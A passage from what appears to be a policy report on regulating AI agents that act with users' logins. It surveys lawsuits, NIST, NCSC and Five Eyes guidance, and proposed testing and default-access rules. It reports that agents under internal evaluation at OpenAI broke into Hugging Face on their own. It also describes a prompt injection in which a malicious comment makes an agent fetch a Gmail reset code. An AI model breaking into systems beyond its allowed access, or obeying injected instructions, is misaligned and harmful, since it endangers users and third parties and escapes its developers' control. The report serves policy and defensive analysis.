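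State attorneys general have been more active, although so far they have focused mainly on an incident that involved no consumer product. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California then opened an investigation. It had extra leverage because OpenAI had made binding security commitments when the state cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story. The commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

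California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No customer had given those agents a login, so even a complete victory for California wouldn't settle who is responsible for a hijacked inbox.

The argument could still matter for consumer agents, because foreseeability would be easy to prove. OpenAI's own help page described how a malicious comment could make ChatGPT agent fetch a reset code from Gmail. A state also isn't bound by the arbitration clauses and damage caps in a customer's contract. But a court may distinguish agents that broke in by themselves from an agent that a criminal hijacked. It may also find that a developer foresaw a risk and still took reasonable care, as carmakers do.

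If courts treat warnings as evidence against the companies that publish them, lawyers will advise companies to publish less. A legal duty to publish warnings would take away the choice to withhold them.

### Standards and guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards that are usually voluntary. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST began work on AI agents on 17 February 2026 and asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. Identity matters because a website can't give an agent narrower rights than the agent's owner unless the site can tell the two apart, and Comet reportedly presents itself as ordinary Chrome. A NIST standard could gain legal force if government buyers required it or if the FTC used it as a measure of reasonable security.

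Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out its view in December 2025 in the article by David C. He recommends that when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it, a principle that came out of an online discussion with Willison. An agent that opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. That would have stopped the Comet attack, but it would also stop an agent from dealing with a whole inbox unattended. David C warns that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, led to a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

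On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting agents, as the American agency CISA (2026) announced. The agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. They also advise against ever giving an agent broad access to sensitive data, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026). Until standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

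An employer that followed this advice would keep an agent like Comet's out of browsers logged in to the employer's main systems. The agencies can't compel anyone to follow it, but if enough large customers did, developers would have a commercial reason to offer settings that narrow an agent's access. Private subscribers would benefit only if developers gave them the same settings.

China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured copies of OpenClaw were exposing users to attack. In March, Bloomberg reported that state agencies and banks had been told not to install it on office computers. A government can quickly impose such a limit on its own staff without deciding whether the public may use the software. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) also mentions a new Chinese policy on agents in general.

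| Tool | Does it reach an agent with a user's logins? | Applies from | Binds all rivals at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, before sale | Yes if installed; probably not if only on a website | 11 December 2027 | Yes, in the EU |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | As above, once attackers exploit a flaw | 11 September 2026 | Yes, in the EU |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for certain uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, in the EU |
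| Data-breach laws | Mainly when a company loses data it holds | Already in force | Yes, within each jurisdiction |
| FTC and state lawsuits | Yes, usually after harm | Already in force | No |
| Standards and guidance | Yes, as advice | Various dates from December 2025 | No |

### What more could they require?

Regulators could require companies to have outsiders test the finished product before general release, using attacks the testers can adapt. The main objection is the cost to small firms. If a test cost $200,000, a company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user, while one with 1,000 users would pay $200. A law could exempt agents with few users and require the test before they grow, since a flaw in a little-used agent can do less damage. There may also be too few testers. Addleshaw Goddard already advises companies to book assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act early because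 assessors have limited capacity.

Tests also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it as its flagship by late November, so a certificate for Astra would have been little use for assessing its replacement. ETSI's browser standard was still a draft 22 months after the EU signed the Act. A law that listed particular attacks would be out of date before it applied. A law would work better if it specified the testing method, such as how many attempts an adaptive attacker gets, and required a new test when the developer changes the model or gives the agent more access.

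Publishing test results would cost much less, at least for companies that already run tests. If every developer had to report the same measures on launch day, none could publish only its best results, and a careful one could show that its agent was safer. Individual customers might ignore the numbers, but business buyers and insurers probably wouldn't. A small firm could publish a short report, and an open-source project could publish results for its default setup.

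Limits on default access would probably do the most good for the least money. A regulator could require agents to start logged out, ask before opening each account, and lose access to everything else during simple tasks such as summaries. These rules don't depend on a list of known attacks, so they would go out of date slowly. They would make agents less convenient, but by the same amount for every company, and users could still choose wider access. To avoid approval fatigue, agents should have to ask for approval once per account, not for every click.

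Staged approval is the strictest proposal. A regulator would decide when an agent could move from a small preview to a million users, much as medicines regulators decide when a drug can go on sale. This would directly prevent a rushed launch, but it would favour large companies, which can afford to wait. Officials would also tend to be slow, because they get more blame for approving a product that fails than for delaying one that works. Approval might be worth the delay for agents that can move money without asking the user, but hardly for agents that only fill in forms.

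Open-source agents are harder to regulate by any of these methods. The European Union exempts free software that nobody is trying to make money from. A foundation that supports software intended for commercial use, as OpenClaw's may do, must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it can't be fined. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw has the full duties of a manufacturer. These rules protect volunteers, but someone who downloads OpenClaw at home runs an agent with the broadest access and has the least legal protection. Regulators could at least press the foundation to turn the sandbox on by default, which would take very little effort.

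Developers can't escape a rule on sales by moving their headquarters, because it applies based on where they sell. But they can leave a strict market until last, as OpenAI did when it opened Operator to many other countries before the EU. Users there would wait longer for something useful, or find an unregulated agent. In the invented example, a three-month delay stopped being worthwhile for society once 75% of the waiting users had switched to an equally risky product. That many users are unlikely to install OpenClaw instead, but the share could grow if users in the strict market had to wait for years.
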